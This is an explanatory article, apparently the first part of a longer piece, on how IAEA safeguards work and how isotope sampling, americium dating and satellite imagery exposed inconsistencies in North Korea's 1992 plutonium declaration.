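# False nuclear declarations exposed by inconsistency in North Korea, Iraq and Iran, and what an AI-compute declaration regime would need

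## What a nuclear declaration states and how inspectors check it

A nuclear declaration is a state's formal account of the nuclear material, sites and past activities that an agreement obliges it to report. Most declarations go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their accounting, inspection and monitoring are called safeguards. North Korea, Iraq and Iran all gave inspectors false declarations, and in each country some of the best evidence came from contradictions, either within the declaration or between the declaration and inspectors' measurements. A government required to declare its AI chips, and what it ran on them, could lie in similar ways.

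The duty to declare comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all nuclear material in that country's peaceful activities. Almost all of these agreements follow one model text from 1972, so inspectors' basic rights differ little from country to country.

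### What the state reports

The process starts with an initial report. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes this as an official statement of all nuclear material subject to safeguards, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the safeguards agreement takes effect. North Korea's agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, so its report was due by 30 May. North Korea delivered it on 4 May, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

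The agency uses the initial report to open a national inventory, which it updates from later reports. The state and the agency divide nuclear plants into material balance areas, zones small enough that someone can measure whatever crosses the boundary. When material enters or leaves a zone, or changes inside a reactor, the state sends an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of that month. The plant's operator also periodically counts and measures all the material on hand, and the state then has 30 days to send a material balance report with a list of every batch attached. These accounting rules don't cover uranium ore, and they apply in full only once the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

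The state must also submit design information about its plants, which covers each plant's layout, the form and flow of the material in it, and how the operator measures that material. Under the original rules, a state could wait to submit this information until 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the agency, asked for it as soon as a government decides to build.

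Inspectors are allowed to examine the plant records behind the reports. A reactor's operating records show how much heat it produced over a given period and where each fuel element was, and from these a physicist can calculate how much plutonium the fuel should contain. A state that wants to falsify a report therefore has to falsify the underlying records too, and make the power log, fuel movements and waste shipments agree.

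### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a state lists forty drums of uranium powder at one plant. An inspector can weigh the drums, sample the powder and compare the results with the list. Those checks will not reveal a forty-first drum stored at an undeclared site, and the inspector does not know where to look for one.

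The IAEA holds that a comprehensive safeguards agreement applies to all the nuclear material a state should have declared, whether or not it did. To look for omissions, the agency uses the state's reports, its own inspections, and other sources. These include public material, such as trade statistics, and third-party information, meaning evidence from someone other than the inspected state, such as another government's record of an export it refused to license.

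Checks on correctness can also expose an omission. If a sample of declared material has a composition that the declared history could not have produced, that history is wrong, and the real one may have produced other material that the state did not declare. The IAEA reasoned this way about North Korea, where a mismatch in the declared plutonium led it to doubt that the initial report was complete.

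### Uranium, plutonium and what their composition records

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight, and only uranium-235 splits readily when slow neutrons strike it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in the product and leaves depleted uranium, which has less than the natural share. The IAEA calls the product low enriched uranium if it is less than 20 per cent uranium-235, and high enriched uranium (HEU) if it is 20 per cent or more. It classes HEU as material that a state could use in a weapon without enriching it further.

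Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors make it. An atom of uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs more neutrons and turns into the heavier isotopes 240, 241 and 242. The mix of isotopes therefore depends on burn-up, the energy drawn from a tonne of fuel. To obtain the plutonium, a plant has to dissolve the used fuel and chemically separate it from the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. This process is called reprocessing, and one period of it is a reprocessing campaign.

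Isotopic composition, the proportion of each isotope in a sample, is good evidence because chemical processing barely changes it. If a state dissolves plutonium, purifies it and casts it as metal, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 still reflects how long the fuel was in the reactor. Uranium-236 forms when uranium absorbs neutrons, so a particle containing it probably came from fuel that was once in a reactor.

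Inspectors can use radioactive decay to date past nuclear activities. David Donohue, who headed the agency's clean laboratory, gives an example in *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002). Inspectors take dust from a hot cell, a shielded room where operators handle used fuel by remote control, and compare its fission products. Cerium-144 has a half-life of under a year and caesium-137 has one of about thirty years, so the ratio of cerium to caesium falls by more than half each year after the fuel leaves the reactor. Inspectors can also date plutonium's last chemical purification from the americium-241 that has built up in it since.

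The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for HEU, which is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent or 125 kg at 20 per cent. For natural and low enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or roughly 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction. The agency also estimates that a prepared state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium.

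### The material balance

The central check on declared material is an equation that any shopkeeper would recognise:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. The closing stock is the amount the operator measures. The difference between the two is MUF, or "material unaccounted for".

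When the material is in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other value needs investigating. Plants that handle powders, gases and solutions almost never get zero, because scales and laboratory results carry some error and operators can only estimate how much material sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA has published the error it expects when a plant closes its material balance, expressed as a standard deviation: 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 per cent for separate waste stores. These figures are based on operating experience from the 1970s.

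The size of a plutonium shortfall means little until someone compares it with the expected error. In a hypothetical example, two reprocessing plants are each 4 kg of plutonium short, and the expected error at each is 1 per cent of the plutonium it received.

| Plutonium, kg | Large plant | Small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 | 20 |
| Received | 300 | 60 |
| Shipped out | 295 | 55 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 25 | 25 |
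| Closing stock as measured | 21 | 21 |
| Material unaccounted for | 4 | 4 |
| Expected error (one standard deviation) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Gap divided by error | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Analysts usually treat a gap as statistically significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations. At the large plant, 4 kg is well below that threshold, and measurement error alone could explain it. At the small plant, measurement error could hardly produce such a gap, so there must be another cause, such as a clerical mistake, unmeasured residue in the pipes, or theft, but the calculation can't show which.

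The problem is worse at the large plant. Suppose someone removes 8 kg, a full significant quantity, from it. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the alarm threshold is two standard deviations (6 kg), the removal triggers the alarm about three times in four. If the agency raises the threshold to three standard deviations (9 kg) to reduce false alarms, the chance drops to a little over one in three. At a plant that processes 800 kg a year, one standard deviation is already 8 kg.

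A diverter can exploit this by taking material and adjusting the books to show the loss, hoping it will pass as measurement error. Or he can leave the books unchanged, so they still list an emptied can at its full weight. The equation then balances, and only measuring the can will reveal the theft. Inspectors calculate how many containers to measure with the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to empty. If there are 100 cans of 2 kg each, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty at least four. Inspectors must then measure 44 cans for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four, or 16 for a 50 per cent chance.

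These calculations cover only declared material, so a state that never declares a reactor or a tonne of uranium can still submit flawless balances for everything else.

### Swipe samples

Undeclared nuclear work tends to leave traces. Ian Anthony writes in his preface to Fedchenko's *The New Nuclear Forensics* (2015) that it is nearly impossible to produce nuclear material without releasing at least a little into the environment. The IAEA collects these traces mainly with swipe samples, which are cloths that an inspector wipes over a surface. Inspectors relied on the method in Iraq in 1991, and the agency made it part of ordinary safeguards in 1996.

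Inspectors swipe surfaces with cotton cloths about 10 cm square. Technicians pack the cloths in a clean room near Vienna with gloves, bags and a data sheet, and test each batch to show that it held no uranium or plutonium beforehand. Only the collector touches the cloth, and an assistant handles everything else. Before they enter the building, the assistant swipes the team's hands and clothing so that the laboratory can later check whether the inspectors carried in any particles it finds. The collector then wipes several cloths over the same patch. In a hot cell, the plant's staff must do the swiping with remote manipulators, under an inspector's direction. The inspector keeps custody of the bags from then on.

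At the laboratory, technicians first measure the radiation from each sample through the unopened bag. They can then analyse the sample in two ways. In bulk analysis, they dissolve the entire cloth and measure the average composition of the material on it, even if it holds less than a billionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. In particle analysis, they lift off individual grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across and examine them one at a time. One instrument fires a beam of ions at the grains and makes an image for each isotope. By comparing the uranium-235 and uranium-238 images, an analyst can calculate the enrichment of every particle in view, sometimes several thousand in a session.

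Bulk analysis measures the average enrichment of all the uranium on a cloth, so it can obscure a single highly enriched particle. If a cloth holds one grain of 90 per cent enriched uranium and a hundred grains of natural uranium of the same size, bulk analysis gives about 1.6 per cent, which looks like a modest step towards reactor fuel. Particle analysis measures grains individually and finds the one at 90 per cent. The measurement of a single grain is uncertain, chiefly because the instrument counts so few atoms of the rarer isotope, so a group of similar grains is stronger evidence than one.

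With quantities this small, a result may reflect contamination from the cloth, the kit, the team, another sample or the laboratory. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the clean laboratory therefore mixes blank cloths and cloths with known added material in with the real samples. The analysts do not know which are which. If they report uranium on a blank, there has been contamination or a mistake, and if they find nothing on a cloth with added material, their method is failing to detect what is there. The agency also sends cloths from the same surface to different laboratories and archives some. When a result conflicts with a declaration, it can ask for a recheck, open an archived sample or send inspectors to collect new ones.

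These precautions can establish that a particle came from the surface in question, but not how much material there was or whether anyone processed it in that room. A few grains could come from a gram or a tonne, and shoes and machinery can carry dust from place to place. Inspectors still have to ask the state for an explanation and test it.

### What the law lets inspectors do

How far they can test it depends on their legal powers, and these differed greatly from case to case.

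| | Ordinary safeguards agreement | With an Additional Protocol | Iraq under Security Council Resolution 687 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Wherever the initial report or an inspection indicates nuclear material; later, agreed points inside plants | Also any place on a nuclear site, and other locations to settle a question | Anywhere in the country |
| Notice | 24 hours or a week, with some routine visits unannounced | 24 hours, or 2 hours on a site that inspectors are already visiting | None |
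| Documents and people | The plant's accounting and operating records | Also relevant production and shipping records | Any document and any person |

Under an ordinary agreement, inspectors first verify the state's initial report through ad hoc inspections. Routine inspections replace these once the state and the agency have agreed on the points that matter in each plant, and inspectors then have access only to those points and the records. If the agency considers the state's information and explanations inadequate, it may request a special inspection, which can go beyond the places open to routine inspection. Inspectors cannot force entry at any stage. North Korea's agreement, which the IAEA quotes, provides for consultation and then for access "in agreement with" the state. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can declare the access essential and urgent and call on the state to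 grant it without delay. After that, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, and report the matter to the UN Security Council.

Before 1991 the agency hardly tested this clause, because safeguards concentrated on declared material. A former member of the Iraq inspection team, interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, says this was because a country that had signed the treaty was assumed, by definition, to keep its word. Inspectors therefore checked that declared material stayed where it belonged and that declared plants did what their owners said. He says the international community as a whole understood the job that way, not just the agency. He had an institution to defend, but the model agreement supports him because it limits routine access.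 Those limits left Iraq free to build most of a weapons programme in places that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

Inspectors in Iraq gained the exceptional powers in the table's last column after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, let them go anywhere without warning, question anyone, demand any document and use whatever technology they found useful. It also ordered them to destroy, remove or render harmless what they found. The same former inspector calls these "dream conditions for verification" and doubts that any state would accept them unless something like a ceasefire forced it to.

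States can choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol. The agency began work on it in 1993, saying it aimed to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and the Board approved the model text in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of specified equipment. Inspectors may visit places on a site to check for undeclared material, go to other locations to resolve an inconsistency, and take swipe samples during these visits. But they may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the state can ask for managed access, which shields commercial or weapons-sensitive details. Newspapers have described this as access anytime, anywhere, a phrase that the former inspector in the PNNL interviews worries is misleading. North Korea's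 initial report reached Vienna in May 1992, five years before the Board approved the Protocol, so inspectors had only the ordinary agreement to check it with.

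## North Korea 1992: plutonium samples that contradicted the declared history

North Korea disclosed in its 150-page initial report, delivered on 4 May 1992, that it had already separated plutonium, which US intelligence had not known, according to 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018). It declared about 90 grams, though officials at the plant told visitors about 100. They said it came from a single reprocessing campaign in the spring of 1990, in which they dissolved a few fuel rods with damaged casings. North Korea called this a scientific experiment, according to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), an account by former US negotiators. Ninety grams is roughly a ninetieth of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, so by this account North Korea had far too little for a bomb.

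The rods came from a reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang. The reactor had run since 1986 on natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons, and held about 50 tonnes of fuel in nearly 8,000 short rods. North Korea named it for its electrical output of 5 megawatts, but its heat output, which governs how much plutonium it makes, was about 25 megawatts. The plant that separated the plutonium, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory, stood nearby and was 180 metres long and six storeys high. When Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, toured it in mid-May, he judged the plant about 80 per cent complete but found only about 40 per cent of the equipment in place.

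David Albright, who worked at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, calculated in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) that the declared plutonium would have required about 450 kg of fuel, or some 70 rods. He drew on IAEA and US officials, and much of the public detail about the samples comes from his article. He put the plant's likely capacity at 110 to 160 tonnes of fuel a year, so at full speed it would have processed the declared rods in a day or two. The plant's size was a reason for suspicion but not proof, because a new plant on a trial run would be much slower, and a country may build a large plant before it has much fuel to put through it.

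North Korean officials also said that in 1975 their scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in a different building, using fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor called the IRT. The officials later used this experiment to explain away some of the inspectors' results.

### Dating the plutonium

IAEA inspectors began work in May 1992. They sampled the separated plutonium, material left in the process equipment and several kinds of waste. They also swiped the glove boxes, sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium through built-in gloves. The operators were willing to help, but they had no proper way to draw the highly radioactive liquid waste, so they improvised. North Korean officials told the IAEA that some of the staff received excessive doses of radiation as a result. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and partner laboratories in Europe and the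 United States analysed the samples, and by July the results had begun to conflict with the declaration.

One conflict concerned dates. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so a fresh batch starts with some number N of plutonium-241 atoms and no americium. The decay constant λ is ln 2 divided by 14.3, or 0.0485 per year. After t years, N × e^(−λt) atoms of plutonium-241 remain, and the rest, N × (1 − e^(−λt)), have become americium. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the ratio of americium to plutonium-241:

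R = e^(λt) − 1, and therefore t = ln(1 + R) / λ

Americium also decays, but with a half-life of more than 400 years, so over a few years the loss is negligible. For samples measured in mid-1992, the formula gives these values:

| Year of last purification | Age in years | Americium-241 to plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 1990 | 2 | 0.102 |
| 1989 | 3 | 0.157 |

If the declaration had been true, every swipe from the glove boxes should have given a ratio near 0.10. Instead, the IAEA found plutonium that dated to 1989, 1990 and 1991. Albright's version of the calculation uses a half-life of 13.2 years, which makes three-year-old plutonium look younger by less than three months, too small a shift to merge three separate years into one.

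The amount of plutonium, N, cancels out of the formula, so inspectors can date a reprocessing campaign as well from a smear on a cloth as from an ingot. For the same reason, the date does not show how much plutonium there was.

The method assumes that purification removed all the americium and that nothing altered the ratio afterwards. Leftover americium would make a batch look older than it is. The North Koreans had also cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have shifted the date either way by dissolving one element more readily than the other. A solvent would have had to remove half the americium and no plutonium to make plutonium from 1990 look like plutonium from 1991, or about a third of the plutonium and no americium to make it look like plutonium from 1989. Plutonium-241 made up less than half a per cent of the plutonium, so after a year there was less than one atom of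 americium for every 4,000 of plutonium. Because solvents might have distorted the dates, the IAEA also sampled nearby surfaces on which no one had used them, and Albright reports that these showed the same kind of inconsistency.

The formula also assumes that a sample comes from a single batch. Suppose a glove box holds residues from 1989 and 1991 that contain equal amounts of plutonium-241. The combined ratio is the average of 0.157 and 0.050, about 0.10, and the formula returns 1990, the declared date. Mixing can therefore hide campaigns. But it can't produce an age outside the range of the batches in the mixture, so a sample that dates to 1991 must contain some plutonium purified in 1991 or later. Because of mixing, three dates don't establish exactly three campaigns. The International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2023) reports that the agency concluded there were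 "at least three", which North Korea denied.

A second purification could still reconcile the dates with the declared quantity. Purifying the same plutonium again resets the americium clock without dissolving any new fuel. North Korea could have separated 90 grams once and later repurified parts of it. The declaration would still have been wrong about the plant's history, but there would have been no hidden plutonium.

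### Plutonium-240 in the product and the waste

The plutonium's isotopes ruled out that explanation. When a plant dissolves fuel, it recovers most of the plutonium as product and loses some to the waste. North Korea declared that its rods had held about 130 grams, of which it recovered 90 and lost 40. Both portions came from the same dissolved fuel, so both should have contained the same share of plutonium-240.

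The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste samples and glove boxes differed from the mix in the plutonium that North Korea presented as its product. Purifying the plutonium twice could not have caused this, because solvents hardly distinguish one isotope of plutonium from another. Fuel with a different history in the reactor must have gone through the plant as well. Demetrius Perricos, who moved from the Iraq inspections to the IAEA division that dealt with North Korea, recalls in the PNNL interviews that Blix compared the problem to two gloves that did not fit. Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, told a Washington audience that one glove was red and the other yellow, so each must have a partner somewhere. He added that the plutonium in one waste tank did not match the plutonium in another.

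The analogy is good because it includes the most important inference. If the waste did not belong to the declared plutonium, it belonged to other plutonium that North Korea had not shown anyone. But the mismatch, like the americium date, comes from a ratio, so a few grams of residue from an undeclared batch would produce the same mismatch whether the batch weighed fifty grams or ten kilograms.

### Burn-up

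The IAEA also calculated from the isotopes that the fuel had a higher burn-up, or energy output per tonne, than North Korea had declared. The plutonium in the samples was slightly more than 97.5 per cent plutonium-239, with about 2.25 to 2.5 per cent plutonium-240. Albright used unclassified US studies of graphite reactors to match that composition to a burn-up of 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne. Fuel at that level contains about 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne.

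More burn-up means more plutonium in each rod, so the declared total was too low. But this contradiction alone would not lead anyone to suspect a bomb, because even at twice the declared burn-up, the same 70 rods would have held roughly 260 grams of plutonium instead of 130. North Korea would have had to dissolve many more rods to get kilograms.

The burn-up result also relies on more modelling than the other two. To show that a rod's burn-up conflicts with the reactor's declared history, analysts have to calculate the burn-up expected for a rod in that position, which requires knowing how the reactor ran. They can compare product with waste without such a model.

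### North Korea's explanations

North Korean officials said the product and waste didn't match because waste from the 1975 plutonium experiment had mixed with the waste from 1990. This is possible for the liquid in a tank, and only records of what went into the tank could have confirmed or refuted it. The explanation doesn't work for the glove boxes, because they stood at the end of the process, where workers handled newly purified plutonium, in a plant that North Korea only began building around 1987.

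The americium dates give a further test. By 1992, plutonium from 1975 would have had an americium ratio of about 1.28, twelve times the ratio for plutonium from 1990. If the 1975 plutonium supplied about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 in a sample and plutonium from 1990 supplied the rest, the sample would appear to date from 1989. Old residue could therefore conceivably account for the 1989 date, but not the 1991 date, because adding old material can only make a sample look older.

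North Korea said the burn-up discrepancy arose because the agency had not allowed for uneven irradiation. It said operators had arranged the control rods asymmetrically in the reactor's first years, which reduced the number of neutrons on one side of the core. This argument is plausible, because even in a reactor that runs normally, fuel at the centre has several times the burn-up of fuel near the edge, so a few damaged fuel rods could differ substantially from a calculated average. The operating records could have shown where the damaged rods had been and how the control rods were positioned at the time, but North Korea supplied few records and none that substantiated this claim. According to Albright, some US and IAEA officials thought that accepting North Korea's account of the reactor would resolve a few of the inconsistencies, but that account would not explain the measurements in the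 glove boxes.

In letters to Blix, which the IAEA published with its 1993 report, North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, wrote that the inconsistencies did not exist and that some IAEA officials had joined a hostile plot and were using intelligence fabricated by the United States. He also claimed that Blix had conceded the agency could make mistakes and had promised to review the results. The charge of bias is weak for the samples, because inspectors took them in North Korea's own plant with its operators' help, and the discrepancies appeared in July 1992, before the agency received the intelligence on hidden waste sites that North Korea objected to most. The charge is stronger for the waste sites, because the agency did depend there on what the United States chose to show it.

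### Grams or kilograms

In January 1993 senior IAEA officials told North Korea that they could not rule out undeclared plutonium, "grams or kilograms". They thought North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the IRT research reactor than it had admitted, which would yield a few tens of grams at most, or taken many more rods from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could yield several kilograms. Dreicer, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, later drew attention to the IRT reactor as a second possible source. Albright said in 2000 that the agency could not tell from its evidence which reactor had made the extra plutonium.

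The higher estimates therefore depended on how many tonnes of fuel North Korea had dissolved, which no sample could show. Analysts estimated this from a pause in the reactor's operation. In December 1993 the US defence secretary, Les Aspin, said the reactor had shut down for 100 days in 1989. Another US official told Albright that this was an order-of-magnitude figure and that the shutdown had lasted closer to 70 days.

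Albright estimated how much fuel the operators could have changed in 70 days by comparing the reactor with Calder Hall, a British plant of similar design where one machine removed about 120 rods a day. At that rate, a single machine at Yongbyon would have needed about 65 days to remove all the fuel and 100 to 130 days to remove and replace it. In 70 days it could have replaced between half and two-thirds of the core. Two machines could have replaced all of it, and no one outside North Korea knew whether the country had one or two in 1989. Albright therefore used a range of 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel and multiplied it by the middle of his range for plutonium per tonne.

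| | Declared rods | Half the core | Whole core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel removed, tonnes | 0.45 | 25 | 50 |
| Plutonium in the fuel, kg | 0.13 | 7 | 14 |
| Plutonium separated, kg | 0.09 | 6 | 13 |
| Share of 1986–1989 that the reactor must have run at 25 megawatts | not calculated | 35 to 40 per cent | about 55 per cent |

The bottom row helps check the others. According to a US official, the reactor had run badly for its first year and a half, which makes it slightly harder to believe that the whole core had reached the necessary burn-up by 1989. The half-core case fits that account better, but it still assumes that North Korea removed 25 tonnes of fuel, when all that anyone had detected was a shutdown long enough to do so.

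So the evidence was much stronger for some claims than for others. Measurements of the samples showed that North Korea had run more than one reprocessing campaign and dissolved more than one lot of fuel. The claim that it had enough plutonium for a bomb also depended on the length of a shutdown, a British refuelling rate and a guess about machinery. Albright himself thought the published estimates might be high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who had underestimated. He put the lower bound at the 100 grams North Korea had declared.

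### What the North Koreans expected

According to Perricos, North Korea let inspectors swipe the glove boxes because it did not understand what it was agreeing to. Through its work in Iraq, the IAEA had only just gained access to laboratories that could analyse such particles, and it had not yet told its member states what the technique could do. When an inspector wanted to take a smear, the North Koreans said yes. "They didn't know what we could learn," Perricos recalls, and they found out "with great anguish".

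He was speaking years later in support of methods he had helped introduce, and he can't have known what officials in Pyongyang were thinking. But Albright also believed that North Korea had been caught by surprise, and pointed out that traditional safeguards might never have revealed the discrepancies. North Korea's later conduct is also consistent with surprise. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US General Accounting Office, North Korea afterwards refused to allow swipe samples, both at the reprocessing plant and at smaller facilities where it was otherwise cooperating.

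What it had tried to hide, meanwhile, were things that a visitor or a satellite could see.

### Two disguised waste sites

The samples could not show how much fuel North Korea had reprocessed, but the total amount of fission products in the waste tanks could give a rough figure, because nearly all the fission products in dissolved fuel end up in the waste. Albright said in 2000 that the waste found at the Radiochemical Laboratory was consistent with the declaration. He presumably meant the quantity of waste, since its composition did not match the declaration. If North Korea had reprocessed tonnes of additional fuel, it must have put the waste somewhere else.

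In the autumn of 1992, member states began giving the IAEA information about two undeclared sites at Yongbyon. The main evidence was a series of US satellite photographs taken over several years. Early pictures of one site, near the IRT research reactor, showed a concrete structure with round and square holes for liquid and solid waste. The pattern was typical of waste stores at Soviet research reactors, and inspectors knew of a similar one in Iraq. Later pictures showed the Yongbyon structure covered with earth and landscaping. North Korea had declared a different waste store nearby, which was new and hardly used.

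The other site was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. It had two storeys in early photographs and one in later ones, because someone had banked earth against the lower floor. Workers also dug two trenches between the building and the laboratory in the winter of 1991–92, apparently to lay pipes. A US official told Albright that North Korea had disguised both sites shortly before inspections began.

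Inspectors had already been inside this building. After Blix's visit, North Korea had invited the agency to see any site, declared or not, and in September 1992 the inspectors asked to see this one. By Albright's account, their hosts drove them to a coal plant on a Friday and, when the inspectors objected, refused to take them further. The hosts relented on the Monday. The inspectors had to leave their equipment at a checkpoint, and military officers then led them through what looked like a one-storey store for military hardware. They noticed recently moved earth around the walls. They saw no sign of a basement, but they had no instrument that could have found one. Afterwards they disagreed about whether the building held nuclear waste.

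The photographs were strong evidence that North Korea had concealed something, and the trenches suggested a link with the reprocessing plant. But the photographs did not show what, if anything, was in the basement. To find out, the agency needed to go back and take samples from below the floor.

### The refused inspection

When the IAEA asked to return, North Korea withdrew its invitation. It said that both sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, that the agency was acting on information from a third party, and that a visit would set a precedent for inspecting other bases. The two Koreas had never signed a peace treaty, and US and South Korean forces were about to resume a large annual exercise called Team Spirit, so a government with nothing nuclear to hide might also have objected. The IAEA answered that military sites were not exempt and that it was interested only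 in nuclear waste there. It also argued that, because the samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, it could not ignore relevant information from a third party.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites, together with the plant's historical records. The agency had never before pressed such a request on a government that opposed it. Perricos says officials had been reluctant to make one because it implied that they suspected the state. When the Board of Governors took up the matter later that month, IAEA staff showed it the satellite images in sequence, with the waste site first in plain view and then covered with soil and planted trees. According to Perricos, the Board had never before been shown evidence against a member state. On 25 February it declared access to the two sites "essential and urgent" and gave North Korea a month to grant it.

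North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Board based this finding on North Korea's refusal to give the agency access to information and places that the Board had called essential. The agency had asked for access because of the isotope evidence, and the refusal was the violation it could prove to its members. The Board found that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons, but it did not find that any had been.

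The Security Council called on North Korea to comply on 11 May. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal days before it would have taken effect, but inspectors still did not see the sites.

### The reactor core in 1994

The fuel in the reactor offered another way to check North Korea's account. North Korea had always said that, apart from the damaged rods, this fuel was the original load from 1986. If it had secretly replaced some or all of the fuel in 1989, the replacement rods would have spent only five years in the reactor instead of eight. Inspectors had a chance to check how long the rods had been there when the operators shut the reactor down in April 1994 to refuel it.

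To use it, they needed to know where each rod had been in the core, because a rod with low burn-up could be either an original one from the edge or a newer one from the centre, where neutrons are several times more plentiful. The IAEA therefore asked to select a few hundred rods from specified places as they came out and set them aside for measurement.

Measuring the total plutonium in the core would not have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986 or only since 1989. Albright estimated the total at 25 kg, give or take 30 per cent, for an average burn-up of 600 megawatt-days per tonne. Producing that much would have taken the equivalent of about 1,200 days at 25 megawatts, which is about 40 per cent of the time since 1986 or about 65 per cent of the time since 1989. A reactor that had trouble early on and later ran well could have operated at either rate.

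On 12 May North Korea told the IAEA that it had already started unloading the reactor. It let inspectors watch the rest but refused to let them choose rods. In talks in Pyongyang at the end of the month, it proposed that they take their samples later from the storage pond. The IAEA refused because no one would then know which part of the core a rod had come from. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* reported that Blix warned the Security Council on 27 May that almost half the fuel was out and that the chance to select rods would disappear within days. North Korea had earlier said the job would take two months, but it was working around the clock with an additional machine that Western intelligence had not known about. On 2 June the IAEA announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed, and by mid-June North Korea had removed most of the fuel.

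GAO quotes the agency as calling the situation "irreversible". North Korea may have hurried in order to destroy the evidence, to pressure the United States, or both. It had made the most direct test of its claim impossible while allowing inspectors to watch. On 10 June the Board suspended most technical aid to the country, worth about $250,000 a year, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA.

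The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework of October 1994, in which North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant in return for two power reactors of a different type. The United States agreed to postpone questions about the 1992 declaration until a large part of the new reactors was complete. During the wait, some of the fission products that could have shown a rod's history were decaying, and the rods themselves were corroding. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the fuel for the US Department of Energy, said at the Washington event in 2000 that his colleagues had tried to track which basket each rod came from while they packed the rods into canisters, but that the North Koreans constantly tried to mix the rods up. North Korea also refused to let the IAEA monitor the liquid in the waste tanks, so the agency could not rule out that someone was altering it.

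In 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years of full cooperation to verify the initial report, but that work never started. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) acknowledges that the agency had never been able to verify that the report was correct and complete.

### Later estimates of the amount

In November 1993, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated a "better than even chance" that North Korea had extracted 12 to 13 kg of plutonium and made one or two bombs. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The 2018 article on 38 North, which is critical of US policy, attributes the figure to guesswork about how long and at what power the reactor had run. It adds that US national laboratories later questioned whether North Korea had obtained enough for even one bomb.

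US agencies never agreed on how much plutonium North Korea had obtained. According to Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook*, the State Department believed that the 1989 shutdown had yielded 6 to 8 kg, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency put it higher. Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* gives 8 to 9 kg of undeclared plutonium as a worst case and notes that the figure was still in dispute. US officials also changed how confident they sounded. According to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, they asserted in late 2001 and late 2002 that North Korea already had one or two weapons. In January 2003, although inspectors had resolved none of the open questions in the meantime, the CIA went back to telling Congress that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two.

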